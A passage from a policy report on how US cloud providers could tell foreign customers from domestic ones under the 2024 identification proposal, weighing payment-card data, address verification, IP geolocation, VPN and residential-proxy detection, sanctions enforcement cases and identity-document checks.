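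The threat of punishment is also weaker. An American who lies to a bank to avoid FATCA often has property or family in the United States, and US authorities have many ways to reach him. They have fewer ways to reach a foreigner abroad who falsely tells a cloud provider that he is a US person, and who may be using an invented name. If he is already prepared to break into American computer systems, the penalty for a false declaration is unlikely to stop him. A provider could add "under penalty of perjury" to its form, but the phrase might have little legal effect without a statute or regulation behind it.

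FATCA's account thresholds also don't fit the cloud proposal's original purpose. A tax authority can ignore small deposit accounts because they involve little tax, but a hacker can do serious damage from a server that costs a few dollars a month. A spending threshold would make more sense for finding foreign customers who train large AI models, because training requires a lot of expensive computing power.

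To test a declaration, a provider needs information that did not come from the customer alone. It usually has one source already, because when a customer pays by card, the customer's bank has probably checked who they are.

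## Payment cards and billing addresses

A bank that issues a payment card normally knows the cardholder's name and address, and has checked at least some of the information the cardholder gave it. A cloud provider that accepts the card receives very little of this information. The provider can find out who issued the card and in which country, and for some countries it can ask whether the billing address matches the issuer's record. It does not learn the cardholder's nationality, which the issuer may not know either.

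### What the card number shows

A card number has up to 19 digits. The first eight identify the issuer, the next group identifies the account, and the last is a check digit that helps catch typing errors, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 7812-1:2017*, a summary of the international numbering standard. A provider, or a payment company working for it, can look up the leading digits in a card network's database.

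Mastercard's *API Data Elements* lists what such a lookup returns, including the issuer's name, the country for which the network licensed that range of numbers, whether the cards are credit, debit or prepaid, and whether they are for consumers or companies. Mastercard suggests comparing the country with the billing address and the place of purchase, and looking more closely if they differ.

Many sellers accept cards through a payment processor, which gives them a short record of each card. The record described in Stripe's *The Card object* has a two-letter country code, the type of card, its last four digits, and the name and address if the customer gave them. It has no field for nationality or immigration status. It also has a "fingerprint", a code that stays the same each time someone uses the same card number, so a provider can notice two customers sharing a card. This works less well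 with Apple Pay and Google Pay, which may supply a substitute number.

A card's country code identifies the issuer's country, not the holder's. A Chinese student who opens an account at a bank in Ohio gets a US card, and the code stays the same when she returns to China.

### How address verification works

The Address Verification System (AVS) lets a seller test a billing address against the issuer's records. As Chase's *AVS and card verification codes* describes it, the check has these steps:

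1. The customer types a billing address into the payment form.
2. The seller's payment system sends the street address and postal code to the issuer through the card network.
3. The issuer compares them with the address it has on file and returns a code for a full match, a partial match or no match, or a code meaning that the check was unavailable.
4. The seller decides whether to accept the payment, review it or refuse it.

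The seller receives only the code. If the address is wrong, the issuer does not supply the right one.

Many issuers compare only the numbers in an address. TabaPay's *Address Verification Service (AVS)* tells sellers that this is all issuers check. Increase's *Address Verification System codes and overrides* gives an example in which "22 Walnut street #23" with the ZIP code 70433-0123 is reduced to 22 and 704330123. Under that method, 22 Oak Avenue with the same ZIP code would also match. Other issuers check more than the numbers. Enfuce's *Address verification service*, written from the issuer's side, says that Enfuce compares the complete street address for US sellers but only the numbers for UK sellers.

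The check rarely covers the customer's name. Of the card networks' own codes listed in Adyen's *AVS checks*, only one, from American Express, shows whether the name matches.

An address mismatch does not necessarily stop a payment. Increase says that neither it nor Visa declines payments for that reason. Chase warns that a missing apartment number can turn a full match into a partial one. A match shows that the customer knows the address on file, or at least its numbers, but not that anyone lives there. The quality of the file also varies because some companies that run card programs can supply their own address data and decide whether it matches, as Marqeta's *Using AVS with JIT Funding* explains.

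Payment companies disagree about where address verification works, but they all include the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. A Visa support page lists only those three. Adyen says issuers elsewhere in Europe must also support it for Visa cards, and Airwallex's *AVS Codes* adds Australia and New Zealand. For a card from most other countries, the cloud provider will probably get an "unavailable" code, which Chase advises sellers to treat as "unknown". Address verification can therefore support a customer's true claim to live in Ohio, but it often cannot check an address in India or Brazil.

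### The payment data in the 2024 proposal

The 2024 proposal would have providers collect the "means and source of payment" for an account. The Bureau of Industry and Security listed several kinds of data under this heading but did not explain what each would contribute. The likely uses are as follows.

| Payment data | What it can show | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card number | The issuer, its country and the type of card | Who is using the card, and from where |
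| Account number | With a bank code, the bank and usually its country | The account holder's nationality or current location |
| Customer or transaction identifier | Which record to request from the payment company | Anything about the customer, without that record |
| Virtual currency wallet address | Past payments on a public ledger, and sometimes the exchange that manages the wallet | The owner's name or country |
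| Equivalent data for other sources | Depends on what the payment service checks and shares | Often the original source of the money |

Most of this data would be more useful after an attack than at sign-up. An investigator with a card number can use a court order to ask the issuer for the name, address and identity documents on file. A provider cannot do this when deciding whether to open an account. Even collecting the card number could be difficult for a provider that uses a payment processor. Stripe's card record, for example, contains only the last four digits.

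The department also asked whether it should require "payment verification" for all prospective customers, but did not say what this would involve. If verification means confirming that a card works and that the billing address matches, a customer could pass with someone else's card.

Virtual currency reveals less about a customer's country than a card does. A wallet address is a string of characters with no country code. K2 Integrity distinguishes hosted wallets, which a financial firm manages for its customers, from unhosted wallets, which the owners control themselves. Hosted wallet firms that do business in the United States must carry out due diligence on their account holders. With an unhosted wallet, there may be no firm that knows who the owner is.

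The Blockchain Association's *Comment Letter for Commerce E.O. 13984/E.O. 14110 NPRM* (2024) complained that the proposal did not discuss digital assets. The proposal's list of payment data does mention wallets, but the department gave no guidance on what a provider should conclude from one. In June 2026 the Treasury's financial crimes unit (FinCEN) and the federal bank regulators proposed requiring identity checks on customers of companies that issue stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a fixed value. That proposal, *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), could let financial firms identify more wallet owners. A cloud provider paid in stablecoins would still need a way to get that information.

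### Why a US card may belong to a foreign customer

Some prepaid cards have no identified holder, and a US prepaid card has a US country code wherever its user lives. Mastercard's database marks "anonymous" prepaid programs, in which the issuer does limited or no identity verification, and separately marks prepaid cards that cannot be topped up. A provider can use these marks to refuse such cards or to avoid counting them as evidence that a customer is domestic, though refusing them would also turn away Americans who have no other card. Some virtual cards, which are card numbers without a plastic card, are prepaid, while others draw on an ordinary account whose holder the bank has identified.

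Foreigners can also open ordinary US bank accounts. As of February 2026, no rules prohibited noncitizens from doing so, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Weighs Bank Citizenship Data Requirements, Reports Say*. Boston 25 News quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objecting to this: "Why can the unknown foreign nationals come and open a bank account?"

The White House considered making banks collect proof of citizenship, but banks lobbied against this. *Trump executive order to stop short of requiring banks to collect citizenship* (Mueller, 2026) reported on May 19 that the president would sign a weaker order that day. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the order does not require banks to collect citizenship or immigration status from every customer, but banks are still expected to ask when there are other signs of risk. The order also directs the Treasury to warn banks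 about red flags. According to the Miami Herald, these include customers using individual taxpayer identification numbers to open accounts without verified legal presence in the country. The IRS gives these numbers to people who cannot get a Social Security number.

The Treasury must also propose stronger rules for identifying the "nominal and beneficial owners of accounts", according to Morgan Lewis' *New Executive Order Pressures Lenders to Account for Citizenship Status* (2026). Such rules might improve banks' records, but they wouldn't help a cloud provider unless the card networks began to pass the information on.

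Under the cloud proposal, a noncitizen's US card makes a foreign customer look domestic only if the holder is abroad and has no green card, such as a foreign student who has gone home for the summer.

Stolen cards are a more serious problem. Between October 2017 and February 2018, Ho Jun Jia, a Singaporean, used the identity and card details of a well-known Californian to open accounts with several US cloud providers, according to the Justice Department's *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power*. He ran up more than $5 million in unpaid charges mining cryptocurrency, and was briefly one of Amazon Web Services' largest users by data volume. He also persuaded providers to give him more computing power and let him pay later. The Californian's finance staff paid some of the bills before anyone noticed the fraud.

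The Star's *S'porean jailed for using identities of two including Riot Games co-founder* (2022) names the victim as Marc Merrill, co-founder of the game company Riot Games. Ho illegally obtained the personal details on the dark web and charged about S$7 million to Merrill's American Express card. He pleaded guilty to 12 charges, and a Singapore court sentenced him to 10 years in prison.

Ho wanted free computing power, and no rule at the time gave him a reason to pretend to be American. But the card and the name would have made the accounts look domestic. It is unclear whether the providers used address verification. It might not have helped, since a thief who buys a full set of personal details may have the correct address.

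Criminals still trade such data. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized a cloud account that hosted systems for subsidiaries of Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. The Washington Times (2026) reported that one subsidiary allegedly ran Telegram channels where people discussed selling stolen card and identity information.

A cardholder may also lend someone a card. A man in Lagos might pay with his sister's card from Houston, and if he enters her address, the issuer will report a match. The card's fingerprint may reveal the sharing if she has an account with the same provider, but families and colleagues share cards for innocent reasons. People who sign up on someone else's behalf cause the same problem on a larger scale.

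The country code on a company card may match the company's country but not that of the person using the account. If a Delaware company gives a card to an engineer in Bangalore and opens the account in its own name, the customer is a US person under the proposal. If the engineer opens a personal account with the same card, the customer is foreign. The code also doesn't show who owns the company, so the Delaware subsidiary of a Shenzhen firm could have an ordinary US corporate card.

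### Domestic customers with foreign cards

The opposite mistake is to treat a US person as foreign because of a foreign card. A US citizen in Berlin will often pay with a German card. A recent immigrant in Chicago may still use a bank account in their home country, and a Delaware company's parent in Munich may pay its cloud bills. All three customers are US persons under the proposal, although the company may have foreign beneficial owners.

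There appear to be no published figures on how common these cases are, but even a small share could outnumber the impostors. In the earlier example of 10,000 sign-ups, 7,010 people declared themselves domestic, including 10 hackers. Suppose 5 percent of the 7,000 genuine US persons and 4 of the 10 hackers pay with foreign cards. A provider that asked for proof from everyone who declared themselves domestic but used a foreign card would question 354 people, 350 of whom had told the truth. It would miss the 6 hackers with US cards.

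A foreign card is therefore a reason to ask the customer for more information, but not enough to classify them as foreign. The provider also cannot rely on address verification to confirm that these customers are domestic, because an immigrant's bank in their home country may not support the check or may still have an old address on file.

### Invoices and resellers

Large customers often pay by invoice, usually with a bank transfer, and may never use a card. AWS ignores any card on file when it works out where an invoiced customer's account is located. It uses the customer's tax registration number or, if there is none, the billing address and then the contact address. A provider's sales staff have usually negotiated a contract with such a customer and can ask for company documents, so the lack of a card matters less than it would with a stranger who signs up online.

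The company that pays is not always the company that uses the service. AWS lets one account pay for several others, but it determines each account's location separately, and the linked accounts do not inherit the payer's tax details. The Munich parent can therefore pay for its Delaware subsidiary without AWS treating the subsidiary as German, as a provider that looked only at the payer would.

When a customer buys through a reseller, the provider may see only the reseller's payment, which could cover hundreds of customers in different countries. The proposal would treat US resellers as providers, though they could adopt the original provider's CIP by agreement. The department estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 businesses. It reached the upper figure by assuming that every US telecommunications reseller might also resell cloud services, so it evidently could not estimate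 the number of cloud resellers closely.

### One customer, four countries

Tax law already forces cloud providers to decide which country a customer belongs to. *Tax location*, from the cloud provider Gcore, says that the company typically uses the billing address and payment method, and that some countries require it to consider other details, such as the IP address. Some tax rules require two pieces of evidence that agree.

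AWS publishes its method with examples. In one of them, a customer has:

- a German tax registration number
- a billing address in the United Kingdom
- a US credit card
- a contact address in France

AWS places this account in Germany, because a valid tax number overrides everything else. Without the number, AWS would look for an address in the card's country, the United States. Neither address is there, so AWS would use the billing address and place the account in the United Kingdom.

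This method produces a definite answer for tax purposes, but it does not settle whether the customer is foreign under the cloud proposal. A customer might have a German tax registration, a card from an American company, a London office that handles the bills, and a responsible manager in Paris. All four details could fit a Delaware company with a Frankfurt branch, which is a US person, or a German GmbH using its American parent's card, which is foreign.

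The provider can infer that the business probably has taxable activity in Germany and that a US institution issued the card. If the issuer confirms the British address, the card matches the billing details and is somewhat less likely to be stolen. If it does not, the card may be stolen, or the bank may have an address other than the London office on file. The provider needs the company's certificate of incorporation to find out whether the customer is foreign.

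The account's location can also affect which company the rule applies to. According to its list of AWS contracting parties, Amazon serves most European customers through a company in Luxembourg. Under the proposal, a foreign subsidiary of a US provider is not a US provider, but it might count as a foreign reseller and therefore need a CIP.

Whether an individual counts as foreign may depend on where the person is, and the Chicago immigrant's internet connection is better evidence of her location than her bank card is.

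## IP address location and VPNs

When a customer opens a cloud provider's sign-up page, the provider receives the connection's IP address and can look up which country it probably comes from. The customer does not type in the address, so they cannot enter it wrongly by accident and would have to take deliberate steps to change it. The country matters under the 2024 proposal because anyone located in the United States counts as a US person.

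### How an address becomes a country

An IP address contains no country code. Companies such as MaxMind, IPinfo, IP2Location and DB-IP maintain databases that link addresses to places. According to Marques and Gasser (2026), in *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers*, these companies combine several kinds of evidence:

- **Registry records.** Regional registries hand out blocks of addresses to internet providers and other organizations, and record who holds each block. The holder may use the addresses in another country.
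- **Routing data.** This shows which network currently carries the traffic for a block.
- **Geofeeds.** These are files in which network operators state where they use their addresses.
- **Delay measurements.** The database company sends signals to an address from known places and times the replies.

The database company then assigns one location to a whole range of neighboring addresses. A cloud provider finds the range that contains the customer's address and looks up its country. Because operators move addresses, an old copy of a database can give the wrong location for an address even if that location was once correct. In the editions that Marques and Gasser used, IPinfo published updates daily, MaxMind on weekdays, IP2Location twice a month and DB-IP monthly.

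Registry records and geofeeds depend on what the address holder reports. Delay measurements depend much less on what anyone reports, because a signal cannot travel faster than light, and its delay therefore limits how far it can have travelled.

### The delay bound

Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. If a server sends a signal and receives the reply one millisecond later, the signal has covered at most 200 km there and back. The machine that replied is therefore at most 100 km away. In general:

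maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A round trip of 30 milliseconds means the other machine is within 3,000 km. If the server is in northern Virginia, the machine cannot be in London, which is nearly 6,000 km away. It could be in Ohio, but also in Toronto or Havana. A shorter delay to a well-placed server can show which country the machine is in. A round trip of 8 milliseconds from a server in Denver means the machine is within 800 km, an area entirely inside the United States.

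The real distance is usually well below the maximum the delay allows, because cables do not run in straight lines and equipment along the way adds delay. A long delay therefore reveals very little about location. A reply that takes 150 milliseconds could come from 15,000 km away or from a slow connection in the next town.

Measuring from several places narrows the area, because the machine must be inside every circle. If a database puts the address outside the overlap, the database is wrong, provided that the measuring devices are where their owners say they are. A location inside the overlap is possible but unconfirmed.

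The bound applies only to the machine that replies. Suppose a man in Minsk connects through a relay in Denver that forwards his traffic. The cloud provider sees the relay's address, and a signal sent there from another machine in Denver comes back within a few milliseconds. The measurement correctly shows that the relay is in the United States, but he is more than 8,000 km away from it.

### How often databases get the country right

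For people who connect directly, the databases are usually right about the country. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them against 37,302 observations with known locations in 175 countries. Some observations came from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small devices that measure internet connections, and the rest from schools where a UNICEF project runs speed tests. Each database put fewer than 1 percent of the observations in the wrong country.

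The databases were much less accurate about location within a country. The median error was 3 to 16 km on fixed connections but 179 to 207 km on mobile ones. Mobile operators route many subscribers' traffic through shared equipment, so a single range of addresses can cover people who live far apart. The share of locations that were off by more than 100 km was 66 to 72 percent in Africa, 53 to 61 percent in Asia and 9 to 20 percent in Europe. Asia still had the fewest locations placed in the wrong country, because most of its errors stayed within national borders.

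A US cloud provider can ignore many of these errors. If a database places a customer in Indiana instead of Ohio, or in France instead of Germany, the provider still knows whether the customer is in the United States. Errors near the border matter more, because a mobile user in Windsor, Ontario, could easily appear to be in Detroit. MaxMind's free database gives a radius meant to show how precise each location is, but Nabi and colleagues found that the true location lay outside it in 51 percent of cases.

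The country errors also clustered in particular ranges of addresses. IP2Location and MaxMind each placed 167 observations from Fiji in the United States, all of them satellite connections. This is the most harmful kind of mistake for a duty that covers only foreign customers, because it makes a foreign customer look domestic without trying to.

Marques and Gasser obtained worse results with a different test. They used about 2.6 billion delay measurements, made by RIPE Atlas in the first half of 2026, to check whether the locations in each database were physically possible. On June 30, the listed country was possible for 93.6 to 98.7 percent of addresses in the older IPv4 format, depending on the database, and for 80.7 to 89.0 percent in the newer IPv6 format. Both researchers work for IPinfo, whose database scored highest in both formats.

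These percentages do not translate directly into error rates for cloud customers. The test can overstate the databases' accuracy, because a wrong country passes if the delay is long enough. But RIPE Atlas often measures routers and the servers of large websites, which are harder to locate than internet providers' subscriber connections. The IPv6 results also worsened in June, when RIPE Atlas began regular measurements of popular services such as YouTube and Reddit.

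*Leveraging Traceroute Inconsistencies to Improve IP Geolocation* (2025) examined addresses whose locations in geolocation databases seemed anomalous. Its method moved about 1,900 addresses, 30 percent of those it corrected, to a different country. The databases had placed too many addresses in the United Kingdom, France and Germany. The 30 percent is not a general error rate, because the paper concentrated on suspicious cases.

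The figure of less than 1 percent from Nabi and colleagues is probably the best guide to customers who connect directly from a home or office. However, the researchers removed addresses that appeared in more than one place, partly to exclude VPNs, so the figure does not apply to people who hide their location. A provider needs to know how many of its customers might be doing that.

### VPNs and proxies

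A customer can appear to be somewhere else by sending traffic through another computer. The cloud provider then sees the address of that computer. The common types differ mainly in whose address it is:

- A **virtual private network (VPN)** encrypts a device's traffic and carries it to a server that the VPN company or the user's employer runs. Commercial VPN servers are mostly in data centers.
- A **data-center proxy** also forwards traffic through a server in a data center, but often only for one program, such as a browser.
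- A **residential proxy** forwards traffic through a device in someone's home, such as a smart TV or a streaming box.

Home devices are the hardest to recognize because their addresses belong to ordinary internet providers. If a residential proxy runs on a television in Columbus, a database will correctly place its address in Ohio, and delay measurements will point to the same place. The television's owners use the same address, and one of them may be a genuine customer of the cloud provider.

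Residential proxy companies offer a wide choice of locations. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes networks with millions of devices across tens of thousands of cities and internet providers. The buyer's traffic normally goes first to the proxy company's servers, which pass it to a home device, according to *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026).

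Many owners do not know that strangers are using their connection. Some devices come with the proxy software already installed, and some people download an app that contains it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) also warns about apps that pay users for "unused bandwidth".

### Action against residential proxy networks

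In May 2024, the US Justice Department announced that it had dismantled 911 S5, a residential proxy service built on infected home computers, and that police had arrested its alleged administrator, a Chinese national named YunHe Wang. The department said the computers were associated with more than 19 million IP addresses, over 600,000 of them in the United States. Wang allegedly controlled about 150 servers and rented around half of them from American companies, which would make him the kind of foreign customer an identification rule is meant to reveal. The service he allegedly ran also sold others a way to avoid such a rule.

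iTnews' *Google busts giant IPIDEA residential proxy network* reports that Google took legal action in January 2026 to seize the domains that controlled IPIDEA, an even more prominent network, and that this reduced the number of devices available to the network by millions.

On July 2, the FBI, Google and other companies acted against NetNut, a competitor owned by Alarum Technologies, a publicly traded Israeli company. The FBI seized hundreds of domains. Two weeks earlier, Krebs had reported that security firms linked NetNut to a network of hijacked devices called Popa (Krebs 2026, *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet*). Alarum disputed that NetNut was a botnet.

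Google Threat Intelligence Group estimates that NetNut had at least 2 million devices. In one week of June 2026, Google saw 316 separate groups of attackers, including criminals and spies, using IP addresses that it suspected were NetNut's. Some of them used the service to reach their own infrastructure as well as their victims. An attacker who reached a rented server this way would show the cloud provider a home IP address at every login.

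The total size of the market is uncertain. The Digital Citizens Alliance, an advocacy group, claims that proxy services use 20 million US connections (Muncaster, 2026, *Twenty Million US IP Connections Used by Proxy Services*). This number is not directly comparable with Google's count of devices or the count of addresses in the 911 S5 case, because one device can have many addresses over several years, and several devices in a home can share one address.

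The seizures have probably made residential proxies scarcer for a time but have not eliminated them. Benjamin Brundage, who runs the proxy-tracking company Synthient, told Krebs that NetNut had gained popularity after the action against IPIDEA. IPIDEA recovered in part by buying and reselling competitors' capacity. Many other brands were selling NetNut's network under their own names, so a cloud provider cannot assume that two proxy brands use different devices.

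### How a provider can detect a relay

The simplest way to detect a VPN or proxy is to compare the customer's IP address with a list of known relays. This works fairly well for those in data centers, because hosting companies hold large, stable ranges of addresses. A cloud provider can flag a whole range without knowing which servers in it belong to a VPN company.

A list of residential proxies has to include the IP addresses of individual homes. Internet providers reassign many of these addresses, so one that a proxy used last week may belong to another household today. Even when an entry is current, the household shares the address with a stranger who is routing traffic through its television or another device. Google warns that people whose devices have become proxies can find their own traffic flagged or blocked.

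A provider can also look for a relay, such as a VPN or proxy, by comparing two response times. A simple network signal sent to the customer's address stops at the relay, but a message that only the customer's browser can answer has to travel on to the customer and back. *Explicit QUIC Proxies for Server-Side Geo-blocking Bypass* (2026) summarizes research by Ramesh and colleagues, who found that the difference between the two times is typically less than 50 milliseconds on a direct connection and more than 50 with a proxy.

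Suppose the man in Lagos connects through a home in Houston. The two cities are more than 10,000 km apart, so the second measurement must take at least 100 milliseconds longer than the first, and the provider will notice. A customer in Mexico City using the same home is about 1,200 km from it, so the difference could be as small as 12 milliseconds and the connection would look direct. A limit of 50 milliseconds could miss anyone within 5,000 km of the relay, though real networks are slower than the theoretical minimum, so the provider would still detect some of them.

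A related test compares the time taken to open a connection with the time taken to set up encryption over it. Many residential proxies open the connection themselves but leave the encryption to the customer's device. *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* says that the two times often differ enough to identify such a proxy. The same paper mentions a sign that does not depend on delay, which is a smaller maximum packet size. Some relays cause this by wrapping each packet inside another.

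These tests can also flag people who are not using a relay. A mobile subscriber's address may belong to the operator's shared equipment, so the simple signal may stop there while the browser's reply has to cross a slow radio link. A satellite connection could produce a larger gap between the two response times. In the earlier example, 7,000 genuine US persons and 10 hackers declared themselves domestic. A test that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the genuine customers would flag 70 people, seven times the number of hackers.

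### Domestic customers who use VPNs

Even a VPN test that made no mistakes would flag many Americans, because ordinary people and companies use VPNs too. Exodus, a Nebraska company that makes cryptocurrency wallet software, routinely recommended VPNs to its customers for privacy and security, according to the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC, 2025). Many employers require staff working from home to use a company VPN. Cloud customers are especially likely to know what a VPN is, since many of them run servers for a living.

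If a tenth of the 7,000 genuine US persons signed up through a VPN, a provider that demanded proof from every VPN user would ask 700 of them for it. It would still miss any hacker who used a residential proxy it could not detect. Blocking VPNs outright would be harsher, because some of the 700 might break their employer's rules by turning theirs off.

Company VPNs can also make domestic customers look foreign and foreign customers look domestic, even when no one is trying to deceive the provider. An employee in Ohio appears to be in Ireland if her firm sends all its traffic through Dublin. An engineer in Bangalore whose employer uses a server in Virginia appears to be in the United States.

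A VPN server's location is weak evidence of where its user is, and using a VPN is weak evidence that the user is foreign. When a customer uses a VPN, a provider would do better to treat the customer's location as unknown and rely on other information. This burdens domestic customers less than treating every VPN user as a suspect, though it leaves the provider with one fewer signal.

### Sanctions penalties for ignoring IP data

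US sanctions already require many companies to consider where their customers are. They generally prohibit Americans from providing services to people in places such as Iran and Cuba, and OFAC can penalize a company that does so even by accident. Several companies that settled with OFAC had IP addresses that showed where their customers were but did not use them properly.

BitPay, a cryptocurrency payment company in Atlanta, paid a settlement of $507,375. It checked the merchants who were its direct customers but not the people who bought from them, although it sometimes received the buyers' names, street addresses and telephone numbers. From November 2017, it also had their IP addresses. OFAC (2021) identified 2,102 transactions by people who appeared to be in Crimea, Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Sudan or Syria. The settlement was almost four times the total value of these transactions, which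 was about $129,000.

OFAC found a similar failure at Bittrex, a cryptocurrency exchange that collected IP and street addresses at sign-up but did not screen them for sanctioned places. People who appeared to be in those places made about $263 million in transactions.

Another exchange, ShapeShift, had less information about its users. It conceded that IP addresses were the "only available indicator" of location that it collected, but for years it screened nobody. It adopted a sanctions program only after it was subpoenaed, and settled for $750,000 in September 2025, according to OFAC (2025). A cloud provider that asks only for an email address and a payment method is in a similar position.

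Kraken, also an exchange, did check IP addresses when customers opened accounts. Some customers signed up outside Iran and later traded from inside it, and Kraken did not block those transactions. It agreed to pay $362,158.70. OFAC (2022) faulted the company for applying its location controls only at sign-up, even though it had IP data for the later activity.

IP data can reveal a customer's location when identity checks do not. Between 2016 and 2021, more than 200 customers of the broker Interactive Brokers made nearly 12,000 transactions from Iran, Cuba, Syria and Crimea. Most had supplied identity information showing that they ordinarily lived elsewhere, and IP data was the main evidence of where they were. OFAC (2025) attributes the broker's failure to block these transactions partly to a software bug and partly to an incomplete list of blocked addresses, which left out Crimea until May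 2019 and the Crimean city of Sevastopol until June 2021. The broker's $11.8 million settlement also covered other violations, such as transfers to sanctioned Russian banks.

TradeStation, an online broker in Florida, had two layers of location checks, and both failed. An employee turned off the first for a software update in June 2021 and forgot to turn it back on. For mobile app users, the second had been checking the address of TradeStation's own U.S. server instead of the customer's address, so they all appeared to be in the United States. A service that should have sent daily alerts expired in September 2021, and staff did not act on the missing alerts for more than eight months. Customers in Iran, Syria and Crimea made 481 trades in the meantime. The company settled for $1,110,661 in March 2026, and OFAC (2026) used the case to urge companies to test their controls regularly. A cloud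 provider that places its sign-up page behind a content delivery network could make the same mistake as TradeStation if it recorded the network's address instead of the customer's.

The Exodus case differs because its staff helped customers get around another company's checks. In 2018, a cryptocurrency exchange that worked with Exodus began blocking users in Iran. On 12 occasions, Exodus employees explained the block to Iranian users but still recommended a VPN. In December 2025, Exodus agreed to a $3,103,360 settlement, which also covered its other support for users in Iran.

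In most of these settlements, the company held data that showed its customers' real locations. None of the settlements depended on a company's failure to detect a well-hidden VPN. However, OFAC's release on TradeStation mentions VPN detection software as a control that may be appropriate, so expectations could rise.

The cloud proposal is a separate rule, and the Commerce Department might not enforce it in the same way. But a provider would already be collecting the IP addresses from which customers use and administer their accounts. If every login to a self-declared US person's account came from Shanghai for a year, the provider would find it hard to argue that it had no reason to ask questions.

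### Foreign addresses and American addresses

IP location is better evidence that a customer is abroad than that a customer is in the United States, for the same reason that a "foreign" declaration is more believable than a "domestic" one. A customer who signs up from an ordinary home connection in Lyon is probably in France, though he may be a US citizen living there.

Nearly everyone who connects directly from the United States has an American IP address, but so do foreigners who use relays there to look domestic. An American address is therefore weaker evidence in a customer's favor than a location in Iran was against customers in the Treasury cases. Someone trying to hide would not have left the Iranian location visible.

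A record of many logins is more useful than a single address at sign-up. Someone who relies on a relay to hide their location may forget to turn it on, and one direct connection from abroad can reveal where they are. But such a connection may also come from a domestic customer on holiday. If the provider sees a home connection in Chicago for eleven months and a hotel in Rome for two weeks, the customer most likely took a trip. The Chinese student who returns to Shanghai for the summer produces a similar pattern, although under the proposal she becomes foreign when she leaves.

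Location cannot distinguish these two travelers, because their status depends on citizenship and permanent residence. The provider has to check their identity documents for evidence of those.

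## Identity documents as proof of domestic status

Most commercial document checks establish who a customer is, but a duty that applies only to foreign customers also requires the provider to know whether the customer is a US person. An Ohio driver's license, for example, can help establish that a customer is a particular resident of Columbus, but it does not show whether she is a citizen or has a green card.

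### How a remote check works

Cloud providers would probably buy document checks from specialist vendors. The customer usually completes the check on a phone, in roughly these steps:

1. **Image capture.** The customer photographs the document. Careful vendors require a live photograph instead of a saved file, which the customer could have edited beforehand.
2. **Authenticity tests.** Software checks the layout and security features, looks for signs of tampering, and compares the printed text with the barcode or machine-readable lines.
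3. **Liveness test.** The customer takes a selfie, and software looks for signs that the camera is pointing at a photograph, a mask or a screen instead of a live person. Some products also ask the customer to blink or move.
4. **Face match.** Software compares the selfie with the portrait on the document.
5. **Comparison with records.** The vendor compares the name, date of birth and document number with the issuer's records or another reliable source. For driver's licenses, state motor vehicle departments support a shared service for this.

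Each step can detect fraud that another would miss. A stolen license will pass the authenticity tests and match the state's records, so only the face match and liveness test can reveal that the wrong person is using it.

Modern passports also contain a chip that a phone can read. The chip holds the portrait, personal details and the issuing government's digital signature, which lets software confirm that nobody has altered the data, as *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) describes. This is much stronger evidence than a photograph of a plastic card. Ordinary US driver's licenses have no such chip, although some states now offer digital licenses with a digital signature.

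### The NIST assurance levels

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes the best-known American standard for identity checks, SP 800-63. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the identity-checking part of the standard's fourth revision. Federal agencies follow the standard, and private companies may choose to.

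The guidelines grade evidence as fair, strong or superior. A bank account, a mobile phone account or a student card can be fair evidence, and a physical driver's license is strong. A passport is superior if the checker verifies the digital signature on its chip, but only strong if the checker just inspects the printed page.

The guidelines then define three identity assurance levels (IALs):

| Level | Evidence | Link between the customer and the evidence | Setting |
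|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One piece of any grade, though fair evidence must have a portrait or other biometric, or allow digital validation | For example, returning a code sent to a verified phone number; a face match is optional | Remote or in person |
| IAL2 | One fair and one strong, two strong, or one superior | A remote customer must prove ownership of every piece, for example through a face match, a code sent by post or a login to an online account | Remote or in person |
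| IAL3 | Same as IAL2 | A comparison of the customer's face or another biometric, of which the checker also keeps a sample | In person with a trained agent, or at a kiosk that an agent supervises by video |

An American with only a physical driver's license cannot reach NIST's Identity Assurance Level 2 (IAL2), but one who also has a phone account in her own name can. NIST designed IAL2 to resist stolen documents and basic forgeries, and IAL3 to resist the more sophisticated forgeries that a foreign intelligence service might well produce. But a provider that rents out servers within minutes can hardly send every customer to a kiosk for an IAL3 check.

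The guidelines also limit error rates. Document software may accept no more than 10 percent of fakes and reject no more than 10 percent of genuine documents. Face matching may wrongly match no more than 1 in 10,000 pairs and wrongly reject no more than 1 in 100. For remote checks, the liveness test must let through fewer than 7 percent of attacks.

None of the identity assurance levels (IALs) requires the checker to establish citizenship. The recommended core details are name, date of birth, address and a government identifier, such as a license number. A checker may collect more, but the guidelines do not cover decisions about eligibility. An electronic Chinese passport counts as superior evidence, so its holder can pass an IAL2 check in Shanghai without being a US person. The check is useful for verifying customers who say they are foreign, but it does not help the provider tell foreign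 customers from domestic ones.

### Which documents prove status

Under the cloud proposal, citizens and green card holders are US persons wherever they are. The table shows which common documents establish either status and whether a checker can compare the document with the customer's face.

| Document | Portrait for a face match | US citizenship or permanent residence |
|---|---|---|
| US passport or passport card | Yes | Citizenship, except for a few holders who are US nationals but not citizens |
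| Naturalization certificate | Yes | Citizenship |
| US birth certificate | No | Citizenship, with exceptions such as births in American Samoa |
| Green card | Yes | Permanent residence |
| Enhanced driver's license | Yes | Citizenship, because the few states that offer it issue it only to citizens |
| REAL ID driver's license | Yes | Neither on its own |
| Ordinary driver's license | Yes | Neither |
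| Foreign passport | Yes | Neither, although the holder may also have a green card or US citizenship |

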